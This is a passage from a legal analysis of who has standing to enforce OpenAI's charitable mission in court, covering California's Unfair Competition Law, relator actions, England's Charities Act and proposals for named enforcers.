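Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will most likely "lead to the end of the world". It also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go very badly. It argues that companies that expect such harm and have no reliable way to control their systems may not lawfully keep building them.

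This theory does not depend on the Foundation being a charity, since it applies equally to Google and Meta. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain is one of the lawyers on the complaint, but the suit would protect the public from OpenAI without addressing the board's duty to the mission.

The plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue. Until 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the general public under the Unfair Competition Law. Lawyers abused the rule by suing small businesses over minor violations to extract settlements, and California's voters changed it. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice being challenged.

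For an advocacy group, that loss can be staff time. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), a doctors' group said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy of penalizing doctors who sent patients outside its network. The California Supreme Court held that this use of staff time could be enough if the group was responding to a real threat to its mission and would have spent the time even without a lawsuit. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view for federal courts a year later, so advocacy groups have a good reason to file in state court.

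The four groups can probably show that they spent money on AI risks. They will have a harder time tying that spending to a particular practice of each defendant. A group that worked on AI safety before OpenAI's July incident must show what it did differently because of the incident.

If the plaintiffs get past that hurdle, they can ask for an injunction but not damages. The order they want, a halt to frontier AI, would be extraordinary. California judges can decline an unfair competition case that would require them to regulate a complicated industry, and the defendants will surely argue that this decision belongs to legislators. The plaintiffs can answer that legislators have not acted and that the incidents in the complaint have already happened. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had responded by the day after the filing.

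A narrower suit under the same law could come closer to enforcing the charitable purpose. California courts let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes, including some that give them no right to sue, unless the legislature has barred such suits. A nonprofit that had lost money could therefore claim that the Foundation engaged in an unlawful business practice by breaching its duties as a charity. OpenAI would reply that section 5142 lists everyone who may sue over a charitable trust, and that a court should not let others use the Unfair Competition Law to get around that list. This reply is strong, because otherwise almost any active watchdog group could do so.

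### Relators in California

Section 5142 also lets outsiders sue as relators if the attorney general authorizes them. An applicant normally submits a proposed complaint and explains why the public needs the case. The relator usually pays for the lawsuit, but the attorney general keeps control and can take it over or end it.

A relator action suits a case in which the attorney general's office has few lawyers and the charity has $167 billion. The San Francisco Foundation's coalition, for instance, could pay for experts on a disputed valuation while the attorney general's staff checked the main filings. A relator doesn't need to have a special interest in the charity, to have donated to it or to sit on its board, and the attorney general can reject a competitor motivated by a grudge.

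But an attorney general who does not want a case brought can deny a relator permission as easily as decline to sue, and courts very rarely overturn such a denial. A relator would also be bound by the attorney general's past agreements. OpenAI would argue that California's promise not to object to the recapitalization binds anyone who sues in the state's name, so a relator would do better to challenge something OpenAI did afterwards.

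Delaware has a similar procedure for the most drastic remedy, ending a corporation's charter. Its corporation law provides for the attorney general to seek this when a corporation has abused its powers, either independently or at the request of a "proper party". For the Foundation, removing directors would usually be the better remedy.

### England's "interested" persons

In England, others can seek permission to sue over a charity's administration even if the attorney general decides not to. Under section 115 of the Charities Act 2011, they include the charity's trustees, "any person interested in the charity" and, for a local charity, any two or more residents of its area. They all need permission from the Charity Commission, the national regulator, which must generally refuse if it can deal with the matter itself. If it refuses, the applicant can ask a High Court judge for permission.

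The courts have not defined "interested" precisely. In a 1988 case about a charity that provided fuel for poor residents of Hampton, in London, the Court of Appeal looked for an interest materially greater than, or different from, that of an ordinary member of the public, and accepted that the local borough council had one.

That test is close to the American special-interest rule, and it would be similarly hard to apply to a charity for all of humanity. A teacher in Nairobi, for example, would fail it. A former director or a nonprofit that depended on the Foundation's grants would have some chance of passing, and a major founding donor might too.

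England's more useful idea is to let an applicant whom the regulator turns down put the same proposal before a judge. An applicant refused by California's attorney general has almost no recourse. The English judge decides only whether the case should proceed, which costs much less than a trial and spares charities from hopeless claims. But the procedure adds months of delay, and a regulator that has already cleared a deal may be slow to authorize a challenge to it. California could adopt the appeal without creating a new regulator by letting a judge review the refusal of relator status on its merits.

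### Proposals for wider standing and named enforcers

In 1981 the American law professor Henry Hansmann argued for letting a nonprofit's patrons, meaning its donors and customers, sue its managers. Patrons pay for the organization's work and may notice when it declines. This would work better for a nursing home than for OpenAI, because ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are customers of OpenAI Group, and many would like a cheaper, faster or less restricted product, which is different from wanting AGI to benefit everyone.

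A legislature could address the old fear of endless litigation by requiring plaintiffs to post security for the charity's costs, or by letting only the first qualified plaintiff proceed. An unrepresentative plaintiff could still settle for something it wanted and leave everyone else bound by the result, so a court would need to approve any settlement, with the attorney general present.

Geoffrey Manne, another legal scholar, suggested in 1999 that charities sign contracts giving private monitoring companies the right to sue. A monitor would have the time and skill that ordinary beneficiaries lack. But a charity that chooses and pays its monitor may pick a lenient one, and a monitor that earns money from lawsuits may file too many.

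Land conservation offers a more tested model. An owner who gives up the right to build on land can name one charity to hold that restriction and a second to enforce it if the first does not. The second charity needs no stake in the land as long as the document names it. Delaware's law on purpose trusts allows much the same arrangement. Anthropic used that law and could have named a safety organization as an enforcer alongside the company and its stockholders.

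California and the OpenAI Foundation could agree to amend their memorandum to let a named nonprofit sue in San Francisco if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock without notice, or if OpenAI Group fails to publish its annual report. OpenAI's planned stock market listing gives the state some leverage to ask for this change. METR and Apollo Research, which now assess OpenAI's models from inside the company, would know more than most candidates, but they might lose the access they need for that work if they had the right to sue OpenAI.

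A named enforcer should probably be able to sue over only a short list of things. A judge can determine from documents whether OpenAI gave notice, held a committee vote or supplied safety staff. If the nonprofit could sue over whether a model benefits humanity, it would become a second, unelected board.
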